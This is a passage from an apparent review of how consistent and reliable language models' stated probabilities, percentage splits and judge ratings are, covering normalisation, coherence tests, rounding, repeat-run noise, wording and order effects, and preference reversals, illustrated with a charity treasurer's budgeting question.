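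A total above 100% is therefore a sign that the model may not know the answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct the confidence in the main answer by dividing it by the total, after discounting overlapping alternatives. This reduces GPT-4.1's 100% for two years to 10%. For Qwen3-8B's written confidences on the trivia questions, the division lowered the expected calibration error from 0.310 to 0.232 and raised AUROC from 0.791 to 0.870. But division can't always show which answers are right. For example, GPT-4.1's written confidences on a set of obscure questions had an AUROC of only 0.607 after division, which is unsurprising if many of the lists looked like the Mufti's.

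Whether dividing by the total gives the right percentages depends on how the scores were inflated. Wang and Stengel-Eskin assume that suggestibility multiplies the confidence in all rival answers by about the same factor. Division removes a shared factor exactly, but it does not fully remove a fixed amount added to every score. For example, if the true probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, the formula with N = 8 and β = 1 gives 58%, 34% and 18%. Normalising these gives 52.7%, 30.9% and 16.4%, which add up to 100% but are still too close together.

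Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that a model that writes all of its scores in one reply can reach the right total by simple arithmetic, whatever it would have answered about each option separately. The user therefore can't tell whether the separate scores would have added up to 100. A treasurer who asks for percentages that add up to 100 gets 50/30/20 from a model whose separate scores would have been 50, 30 and 20, but also from one whose separate scores would have been 100, 60 and 40.

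Separate answers do not always produce such large totals. In Jhang's experiment with three options and calculable probabilities, the average total was 100.3 when the four models scored each option in a separate conversation. It was 102.6 when the prompt asked for scores that add up to 100, so the models didn't always follow that instruction. Some of the separate totals were above 100 and others below, and rescaling the scores to add up to 100 reduced their average error by about 1.5 points. The totals may have stayed so much closer to 100 because Jhang's problems supplied everything needed to work out the answer, unlike a question about an obscure official.

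### Correct totals, conflicting probabilities

A list of percentages can add up to 100 and still contradict the probability the same model gives for one of the items in a separate question. Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, looked for such contradictions in 1,000 small artificial problems with exact answers. In one problem, the correct probability of an event was 69.4%. Jev gave it 84% in answer to a yes/no question and 97% when the event was one of two options whose probabilities had to sum to 1. Both answers met the requirements of their format. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.10 for referring the case to someone else, so that acting makes sense only above 90%. The 84% answer would then lead to a referral, and the 97% answer would lead to acting. With these penalties, the two formats led to different choices in 32.8% of the problems.

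Chen and Li also compared the yes/no probability of a broad event with the sum of its parts in a full list, as in the treasurer's "a van" and "this van or that van". The two figures differed by an average of 18 percentage points for Jev and 36 for Kev-4B. For a third model, the chat version of Qwen3.5-4B, the token probabilities of an event and its opposite, taken from separate questions, added up to about 180% on average instead of 100%. Swapping the order and labels of "yes" and "no" reduced the excess from 80 points to 44, so a preference for certain answer labels may explain part of it.

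Yet contradictions are an imperfect guide to accuracy. Kev-4B's answers contradicted each other more than Jev's did on both of these tests, but the probabilities in its full lists were closer to the truth on average.

Those tests used decision models and token probabilities. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven chat models, all of them current in autumn 2026, on probabilities that they wrote out. The test relies on the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event is the average of its probabilities in each possible situation, weighted by how likely each situation is:

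$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

In one problem, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The models have to judge from the sources' track records whether one of them, a gazette, is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the gazette is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless, so the overall probability must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked for each of these figures in a separate conversation, so the models couldn't adjust one to fit another.

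The models' probabilities for all the possible situations nearly always added up to about 100%, with a typical error of at most 2 percentage points. The models did less well on the law of total probability, possibly because their answers changed with the wording or because the answers conflicted whatever the wording. To tell these explanations apart, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, including "How likely is it that…" and "Estimate the probability that…".

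The calculation starts with the gap between a model's direct answer and the figure implied by its other answers. Potash measured it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Gaps of +0.4, −0.4 and 0 in the three wordings average out to zero and suggest noise. Gaps of +0.3 in all three suggest a real conflict. The average of three noisy gaps won't be exactly zero, though, so Potash subtracted the noise that one would expect to remain:

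$$\text{persistent part} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average gap for question i across the wordings, n is the number of questions and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average variance between wordings. If the difference under the root is negative, it counts as zero. A model that is erratic but has no underlying conflict should score about zero.

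| Model | Typical miss of the total (points) | Average gap in the law of total probability (points) | Rewording noise (log-odds) | Persistent part (log-odds, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) |
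| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) |

Four models were persistently incoherent (the interval in the last column excludes zero), although GPT-6.1 Sol's incoherence was small. GLM and Gemini were about equally noisy. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero, so asking several times and averaging would help, but averaging would not remove Gemini's conflicts. DeepSeek was exact on most questions and consistently wrong on a few.

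The conflicts mostly went in different directions on different questions, so no fixed correction would remove them. Longer reasoning didn't help either, as the two models with the smallest average gaps wrote the shortest reasoning. The gaps were close to zero on simpler problems that stated every number, and largest where a claim depended on several linked facts and the prompt described the sources only in words. The charity's question is more like the second kind. However, the intervals are wide because there were only 83 comparisons per model.

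Within each model, direct answers with a large gap were also less accurate, on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the truth as those with a small gap. This is partly inevitable, because two figures that disagree can't both be right. The totals didn't show which answers were likely to be inaccurate. Potash also rescaled the models' probabilities for the possible situations to add up to exactly 1, which closed at most about a quarter of the average gap.

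The treasurer can apply the same test without knowing which project is best. In separate conversations, the treasurer asks the model for the probability that the charity will find a driver, the probability that the van is the best project if the charity finds one, and the probability that the van is best if it doesn't. Answers of 70%, 65% and 10% imply 0.7 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 48.5%, which is close to the van's score of 50. Answers of 70%, 40% and 10% imply 31%, which contradicts that score. Either set of answers could accompany a reply of 50/30/20, because the model could have found the final 20 by subtraction, so a correct total is only weak evidence that the judgments behind it are coherent.

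## How much scores change with repetition, wording and scale

The treasurer who gets 50/30/20 today might get 40/35/25 tomorrow, or after asking about "bookkeeping help" instead of a part-time bookkeeper. The change could come from random variation between replies, the wording, or the scale the model has to use. Researchers have measured all three effects, mostly in models' stated confidence in one answer or in the ratings and verdicts of models used as judges. Those numbers did not have to sum to a fixed total, so the results apply to the treasurer's percentages only by analogy.

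### Round numbers and rating scales

Language models tend to write round numbers, which leaves most of a 0–100 scale unused. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and rate their confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78.2% to 92.1% of its ratings. Gemini gave a rating of 100 to 68.4% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right.

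The reports are also concentrated when measured by entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its reports over the scale. A model that used all 101 values equally often would have an entropy of 6.66 bits, but the six models had 0.95 to 1.88 bits. Using n values equally often gives log₂ n bits, so the reports were about as concentrated as if each model had used only two to four values equally often.

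Yet the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88. A model can achieve this with only a few distinct scores. Suppose it writes only 80, 90 and 95. Its right answers get these scores 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and its wrong answers get them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A randomly chosen right answer then scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.72, and ties with it with a probability of 0.21. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it is about 0.83. However, a reader can't use these scores to tell which of the many answers at 95 is most likely to be right.

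A similar habit of rounding to multiples of 5 would make percentages with a fixed total less precise. Three whole numbers can add up to 100 in 5,151 ways, but three multiples of 5 can do so in only 231. If the model would score the projects 36/34/30 on a fine scale, it might round to 35/35/30, which hides the van's lead, or 40/30/30, which exaggerates it.

Dai and Wang also tried scales of 0–5, 0–10, 0–20 and 0–50. They compared them by *metacognitive efficiency*, which measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to how well the model does on the task. A value of 1 is ideal, and 0 means the confidence carries no information. The 0–20 scale did best for all six models and for a seventh, smaller one. GPT-5.2 improved from 0.92 on the usual scale to 0.95, and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The advantage stayed the same in further tests with random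 sampling and, for GPT-5.2, with other wordings.

The 0–5 scale did worst for every model, perhaps partly because of the measure used. The measure rescales confidence to run from 0 to 1, then sorts it into high and low at cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 passes either cut-off. On the 0–20 scale, a 19 passes the lower cut-off and a 20 passes both, so the measure can detect a difference that the 0–5 scale cannot record.

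The models adapted poorly to unusual ranges. When the range was 0 to 73, 76.8% of GPT-5.2's reports were still multiples of five, although only 15 of the 74 permitted values are. When it was 3 to 38, between 8.6% and 21.2% of each model's reports fell clearly outside it. When it was 60 to 100, the models' answers clustered near the top instead of spreading across the range, and the models' efficiency fell. None of this should happen if the models first settled on a degree of confidence and then converted it to the requested scale.

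The scales ranked differently when models rated texts. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six model judges and twelve graduate students rated the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if two raters give identical numbers and falls if one is stricter than the other, even when both rank the items the same way. The models' average ratings agreed most closely with the students' on the 0–5 scale (0.853), followed by 0–100 (0.840) and 0–10 (0.805).

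The two studies are compatible. Dai and Wang required whole numbers, so their shortest scale had six possible answers, while Li and colleagues allowed fractions such as 3.5. The studies also had different goals, since one measured agreement with people and the other measured how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The best scale in the ratings study also varied by task. It was 0–100 for judging how similar two sentences are and 0–10 for judging chatbot answers, though each kind of task had only 25 items.

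It matters more to the treasurer whether one model gives the same item equivalent ratings on different scales. When the models judged whether statements were toxic, each model's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95. When they rated chatbot answers, it averaged 0.74, and only 0.48 for the small model Mistral 7B. The charity's question is closer to rating chatbot answers because it has no clear criterion, so a project that gets 7 out of 10 would not necessarily get 70 out of 100. However, some of this disagreement may not come from the scale, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and their ratings could have changed even on the same scale.

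### Repeating the same question

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, measured that variation by running three model judges three times with identical prompts and settings. The judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the original article, rated other summaries from 1 to 5, and chose the better of two chatbot conversations. The measure of agreement between runs was Krippendorff's alpha:

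$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between the runs, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same scores were assigned to the items at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and many researchers require at least 0.8.

| Judge | Alpha, labels | Alpha, comparisons | Accuracy of labels, one run | Majority of three runs | No random sampling |
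|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Even Qwen3-32B, the most consistent judge, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the conversations. In the 1-to-5 ratings, Qwen3 and DeepSeek were fairly consistent when rating summaries for coherence and factual accuracy, but all three judges had low alphas for fluency.

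Alpha can be low even when the scores are fairly stable. If two unrelated sets of labels each give the same label to 95% of the summaries, they will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives an alpha slightly below zero. This may explain the fluency ratings, if nearly all the summaries were fluent. Alpha measures noise relative to the real differences between items. The treasurer needs to make the same comparison, because a five-point change could reverse the van's lead if it is 4 points but not if it is 40.

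Turning off random sampling, so that the software always takes the most probable token, didn't make the labels more accurate (last column of the table). Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that it hurts performance, but the differences from a single ordinary run are at most one standard deviation. A majority vote beat no sampling more clearly, by 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points.

One reason is that a fixed reply hides how close the decision was. Suppose a model would write 40 for the van with a probability of 0.55, and 30 with a probability of 0.45. Without sampling, it writes 40 every time, which looks like certainty, while the average over many sampled replies would be 35.5. (The probability-weighted scores in *TrustJudge* recover that average from a single reply.)

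Commercial services often give different replies to the same prompt even at a temperature of 0. In *Same Input, Different Scores*, Lau (2026) had five models rate answers from a company's chatbot between 0 and 1 for relevance, accuracy and completeness, ten times each at temperatures of 0 and 1. Ratings of completeness varied most. Lowering the temperature nearly eliminated the variation for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly reduced it for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It made little difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's ratings of completeness varied slightly more at 0 than at 1. At a temperature of 1, Gemini's ratings were steady on most questions, but its accuracy ratings for a few answers switched between 0 and 1, which an average can conceal.

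Pairwise verdicts also vary when repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but the rate exceeded 20% for more than a quarter of the pairs. For one pair, the most common verdict appeared in only 44% of the trials, which is possible because the judges could also declare a tie. The order of the answers changed at random between trials, which may have caused some of the differences.

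At a temperature of zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan also calculated how many trials at the usual temperature were needed to reproduce the majority verdict from all 50. A single trial matched that verdict 86.6% of the time, and matching it 95% of the time took 11 trials on average. For the less stable half of the pairs, 15 trials matched it only 90% of the time. These figures don't measure whether the majority verdict is right.

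The same judges rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. Repeated ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, while the average gap between the two answers in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. If one answer is rated 8 and the other 9, each only once, that is therefore weak evidence that the second is better.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) examined how this noise affects rankings. Four judges compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed older model, repeating the comparisons ten times at a temperature of zero. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Where Gemini's verdict ever changed, it did so about 40% of the time. Haiku's steadiness seems to conflict with Lau's results, but verdicts are less sensitive than ratings because a clearly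 better answer can still win even if its score changes a lot.

Gemini's noise mostly averaged out in the final ranking. The top three models in its ranking were the same in all ten runs, although some neighbours in the middle changed places. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Rankings like these average over hundreds of questions, so a few changed verdicts barely matter, but the treasurer is asking only one question and doesn't have that protection.

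Ayyagari suspects, but did not test, that the remaining variation comes from how cloud services run the models. Servers process many requests together, which can change the order in which numbers are added. Because computers round at each step, a different order can change the last digits of a token's score. If two tokens are almost tied, this may change which one the software picks, which then affects the rest of the reply.

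### How noise changes a ranking

Suppose the model's percentages for the three projects average 38 for the van, 34 for the website and 28 for the bookkeeper over many replies. Each score has a standard deviation of 5, which is plausible given the 0.6 points that Yagubyan found on a 10-point scale. Because of the fixed total, the correlation between any two scores is −0.5. The van's lead over the website then averages 4 points, with a variance of

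$$5^2 + 5^2 - 2 \times (-0.5) \times 5 \times 5 = 75$$

The standard deviation of the lead is the square root of 75, or 8.66 points, more than twice the lead itself. If the variation follows a bell curve, the chance that a single reply puts the van ahead is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{4}{8.66}\right) = \Phi(0.46) \approx 0.68$$

with Φ as in Thurstone's formula. About one reply in three would rank the website above the van. Without the negative correlation, the van would be ahead 71% of the time, so the fixed total makes the order slightly less stable.

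Averaging independent replies divides the noise by the square root of their number. With 16 replies, the standard deviation of the average lead is 8.66/4, or 2.17 points, and the chance that the van comes out ahead rises to Φ(1.85), about 97%. Averaging the scores works better than counting how often each project wins. With 15 replies, averaging puts the van ahead of the website 96% of the time, compared with 93% for counting, because counting gives a 1-point lead the same weight as a 20-point lead.

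The number of replies needed grows quickly as the true average lead shrinks. A 95% chance of the right order takes 13 replies if that lead is 4 points, but 203 if it is 1 point. The treasurer can't know the true lead in advance. If 16 replies give an average lead of 4 points, the usual 95% margin of error is 4.2 points either way, so the replies don't quite rule out that the website is ahead. These calculations apply only to replies from separate conversations, since a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it.

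### Wording and order

Rewording a request for confidence usually changes the numbers only moderately. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), stated confidence had an average robustness score (higher is more stable) of 0.99 when researchers reworded the request for an answer and 0.91 when they reworded the request for confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less robust. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings on 100 questions. One asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet to rate their confidence, and the other asked them to accompany the answer with a confidence score. The two sets of scores correlated highly (0.84 to 0.88), but the correlation would be the same if one wording made every score ten points higher.

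Verdicts change more easily when the decision is close. Yagubyan wrote two prompts with the same meaning and ran each 20 times on ten pairs of answers. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the majority of 20 verdicts can change by chance when a judge's verdicts are split almost evenly.

Smaller edits can matter too, as Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*. Seven judges rated texts at a temperature of zero, using the original instructions and three altered versions: one with typing errors in five important words, one with three extra line breaks and one with five synonyms. To separate the effect of the instructions from the quality of the texts, the researchers used a model from educational testing:

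$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}$$

This gives the probability that text j gets a rating of at least k under version p of the instructions. The text's quality, $\theta_j$, is the same for every version. The versions can differ in how sharply they separate good texts from bad ones, $\alpha_p$, and in how good a text must be to reach each rating, $\beta_{pk}$. For example, suppose $\alpha_p$ is 2 and a text's quality is 0.7. If the threshold for a rating of 4, $\beta_{p4}$, is 0.5, the text has a 60% probability of reaching it. If a typing error in the instructions raises the threshold to 0.8, the probability falls to 45%.

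Choi and colleagues then tested whether the ratings were about equally precise under all four versions, varying by no more than 10%, and whether at least 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences between texts. Only 15 of the 98 combinations of judge and text criterion passed both. The 10% limit is strict and applies to the ratings' precision, so a failure doesn't show how many points a rating moved. More detailed instructions often helped, but not always. For ratings of how natural a dialogue was, detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning together cut GPT-4o's variation between versions from 28% to 1%, but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 11% to 47%.

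The name of an option can also affect its score. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small models a question with an answer already filled in and let them write only the probability that it was correct. For trivia questions with several accepted answers, the models gave the standard form of an answer 11.4 points more confidence on average than another correct form of the same answer. The difference vanished when the two forms were identical, so the wording was responsible.

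By comparison, a correct answer got only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong one across all the sets of questions, and in 22% of the pairs the wrong answer got more. The models also used the standard form much more often themselves, which suggests that familiar phrasing partly explains its higher scores. Larger models may be less sensitive to phrasing, but it could still favour a project listed as "a delivery van" over one listed under a name that only the charity uses.

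Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang measured the probability of the same answers after a bare question and after the prompt that had originally produced them. The average rose from 0.15 to 0.73. The order of the answers also changed, with AUROC rising from 0.57 to 0.76.

Most tests of option order have used pairs. In one of Ayyagari's early tests, a judge changed 2.86% of its verdicts between repeated runs with the answers in one order, and 2.89% with the order reversed. The same model won overall in both orders, but the two models differed greatly in strength, so the order of their answers had little chance to matter. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in 21 of 29 closely matched pairs, though a preference for its own answers may explain part of this.

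A judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly and still be strongly affected by the order of the answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. Two judges in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, so they almost always repeated their verdicts, but they also had a position bias above 0.10, which the researchers class as severe. In the extreme case, a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly reliable but useless for comparing answers.

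Scores can be stable because the model ignores what it is supposed to assess, as with GPT-4o's nearly flat percentages for Pampers in Sun and Zhang's experiment. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a judge's reliability does not limit how good or bad it is in other respects. It also reports that judges blind to the quality they were meant to assess still reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets, so moderate agreement with such labels is weak evidence that a judge is assessing the right quality.

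### Why averaging cannot remove a bias

Repetition removes only what differs between repetitions. The van's lead over the website in one reply can be written as

$$d = \mu + b_w + e$$

where μ is the average lead over all reasonable wordings, $b_w$ is the shift that wording w produces every time, and e is noise that differs from reply to reply. Averaging many replies to the same wording makes e vanish, but the result approaches $\mu + b_w$ rather than μ.

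Suppose μ is still 4 points, but the treasurer's prompt uses a familiar name for the website and an awkward one for the van. This lowers the van's average lead by 6 points, to −2. A single reply now wrongly puts the website ahead 59% of the time, an average of 16 replies does so 82% of the time, and an average of 100 replies does so 99% of the time. The treasurer might take the small margin of error on that last average as proof that the ranking is right.

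Varying the wording helps if different wordings push the lead in different directions. Let these shifts average to zero, with a standard deviation of 6 points, and keep the noise from the earlier example. The treasurer can divide 16 requests in several ways:

| Wordings × replies to each | Standard deviation of the average lead | Chance that the van is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 6.4 | 73% |
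| 4 × 4 | 3.7 | 86% |
| 16 × 1 | 2.6 | 94% |

Ordinary noise shrinks equally in all three cases because the total number of replies is the same, so only the effect of the wording differs. Potash relies on the same idea in using three wordings to separate noise from incoherence. Order is easier to deal with than wording, because three projects have only six possible orders. If each place on the list adds or removes a fixed number of points, three orders are enough, provided each project appears once in each place.

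Rewording the prompt cannot cancel a bias that affects every wording, such as a model's interpretation of what makes an answer good. In Lau's study, the two Claude models gave one answer almost zero for relevance because it described business tools rather than what the assistant could do, while the GPT and Gemini models rated it highly. More runs would make each model's average more precise but would not bring the averages closer together. Ayyagari found the same limit in rankings. Of 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, 12 held in every run of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held for every judge that tested them.

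## Whether stated scores agree with choices and with other questions

Asking a different question whose answer should follow from the 50/30/20 scores is a stricter test than rewording the original question. For example, the model could be asked for the most that the charity should pay for each project. The stated percentages failed a test of this kind in Sun and Zhang's diaper experiment. Other researchers have run similar tests on stated prices, rankings, sums of money and probabilities.

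### Two prices that must fit together

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a customer, such as a traveller who mainly wants a short trip but still cares about the price. They asked the models for the most this person would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. In a separate question, they showed the models two offers with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good.

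Suppose the traveller would pay at most $400 for a slow flight and $500 for a fast one. The slow flight costs $300 and the fast one $360, so the slow flight leaves the traveller $100 better off and the fast one $140. The fast flight is the better offer by $40, which means that its price could rise by $40 before the two offers were equal. In general, if $U(x)$ and $U(y)$ are the most the person would pay for two items with listed prices p and q, the change r in the second price must satisfy

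$$U(y) - (q + r) = U(x) - p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

If a model gives these two maximum prices but answers +$15 to the second question, it contradicts itself about how much better one offer is than the other, though both answers still favour the fast flight. If it answers −$20, the two answers favour different flights.

Ford and colleagues made 48 such comparisons for each model. They asked every question 15 times in separate conversations and compared the averages. They also searched for the set of values that best fit all of a model's answers and measured the remaining error as a percentage of the listed prices.

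| Model | Answers disagree | Answers support opposite choices | Remaining error, flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
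| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The first column counts disagreements larger than sampling noise can explain. Qwen has the fewest, but its remaining error is the largest for both flights and hotels. Its replies probably varied more between conversations, which makes real disagreements harder to detect, so its low count doesn't show that it is consistent.

The models were much better at keeping the order of the offers than the distances between them, most clearly for hotels. In 37 of the 72 hotel comparisons, the two answers differed by at least a quarter of the average listed price, even at the low end of the margin of error. Yet they supported opposite choices in only one of the 72. The hotel offers cost $100, $550 or $1,000 a night and had between half a star and five stars, so many were far apart, and an error of $100 rarely changes which of two such offers is better.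 Flights had much smaller errors relative to their prices, but the answers supported opposite choices more often, in 12 of 108 comparisons. Whether the order stays the same therefore depends on how close the options are, as well as on how large the errors are.

The counts of opposite choices are also conservative, because Ford and colleagues counted a case only if each average clearly favoured one offer, which excluded near-ties. Someone who asks each question only once would probably see more contradictions than the table shows.

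The models' price differences also didn't always add up. If flight B is $30 better than flight A, and C is $20 better than B, then C should be $50 better than A. The direct answer and the sum of the steps disagreed in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, depending on the model, but supported opposite choices in at most 4.2%. In an extra test on four sequences of offers, the gap widened as the steps became smaller. For GPT-OSS, it grew from 8.3% of the price with two steps to 36.2% with sixteen. Rounding could cause this, since a model that rounds each $3 step to $5 would get a total of $80 for sixteen steps instead of $48.

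The results don't show which answer is wrong, or whether either matches what a real customer wants. Ford and colleagues collected no human data, and they point out that people's stated prices also shift with the framing of the question, so it is unknown whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. The test also assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which fails when money is tight. A traveller with only $400 may give that as the maximum price for both flights, but would still prefer the fast one at the same price. Ford and colleagues used only one wording for each type of question and a small set of invented offers.

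The answers in this study were dollar amounts without a fixed total, so the results apply to percentages only by analogy. If they do apply, a 50/30/20 split is better evidence that the van comes first than that it deserves half the money.

A smaller experiment found a similar pattern when only the answer format changed. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 said which of two tasks they would rather work on, such as writing a poem or designing a water filter, either in free text or in a fixed format that forced a choice. A Bradley–Terry fit to these choices gave each task a rating relative to doing nothing. Tasks that rated above doing nothing in one format also did so in the other, and the same held for tasks that rated below it, but the sizes of some ratings differed by more than the margin of error. Free text also let the models refuse to choose between two harmful tasks, which left fewer comparisons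 for rating those tasks.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Choices and prices can also contradict each other in a consistent direction. The best-known example is Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), which asked 173 students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets. One bet might offer a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. An hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

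The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of them priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite contradiction, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, was rare, and 144 students never made it. Across all pairs, 42.5% of answers showed the first pattern and 3.1% the second. The first pattern was also more common when 14 other students played for real money (32.1% against 4.8%).

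Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards for the bet's other features. A choice has no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less. Economists call the result a *preference reversal*.

An experiment in 2026 looked for preference reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5, using 25,920 requests. The models chose between two gambles in one conversation and priced each gamble in another. Let c be the share of choices in which a model picks the safer gamble, and v the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble gets the higher price. A randomly drawn choice and a randomly drawn pair of prices then contradict each other with probability

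$$c(1 - v) + (1 - c)v$$

At the models' lowest reasoning settings, 38.9% of cases followed the classic pattern and 9.5% followed its opposite, for a total of 48.4%. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4% and 5.3%, for a total of 30.7%. The models could compare gambles, since they rarely contradicted themselves when one was clearly better than the other. The contradictions arose mostly when a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize.

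These totals measure something different from the students' similar results. Each student contradicted their own earlier answer, while the models' answers came from separate conversations and could conflict by chance. If a model picked the safer gamble half the time and also priced it higher half the time, the formula would give 50%, even though both methods favored that gamble equally often. The gap between c and v is a stricter measure because it is the smallest share of contradictions that any pairing of the answers could produce. It averaged 34.2% with the lowest settings and 27.1% with the highest, so random pairing explains only part of the totals.

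Even a large gap between the two rates doesn't prove that the underlying preference has changed. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) make this argument about people in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. Suppose someone always slightly prefers the safer gamble but is erratic when choosing and careful when pricing. This person might choose the safer gamble 60% of the time and price it higher 95% of the time, a 35-point gap with only one preference behind it. If noise is equally likely to push an answer either way, a stable preference requires only that both rates be on the same side of 50%. Rates of 80% and 35% would break that rule. The average gap in the 2026 experiment doesn't show how many pairs of gambles broke it.

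O'Donoghue and colleagues applied similar reasoning to 747 past experiments with people. In 80% to 90% of them, the overall rates were compatible with stable preferences. When they linked each person's choices to the same person's valuations and assumed the noise follows a bell curve, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. But the deviations had no consistent direction. People looked more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half, so the classic reversal may be less general than its fame suggests.

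The question is easier to settle with language models than with people. Researchers can ask one model the same question hundreds of times and estimate both rates for each pair of gambles, whereas experiments with people almost always have to combine the answers of many individuals.

The 2026 experiment tested prices rather than percentages. If asking for percentages also makes the model focus on the size of the benefit, it might give the treasurer's website project the highest score because it could bring in many new donors, but choose the safer van if it could name only one project.

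### Options that a model will not rank

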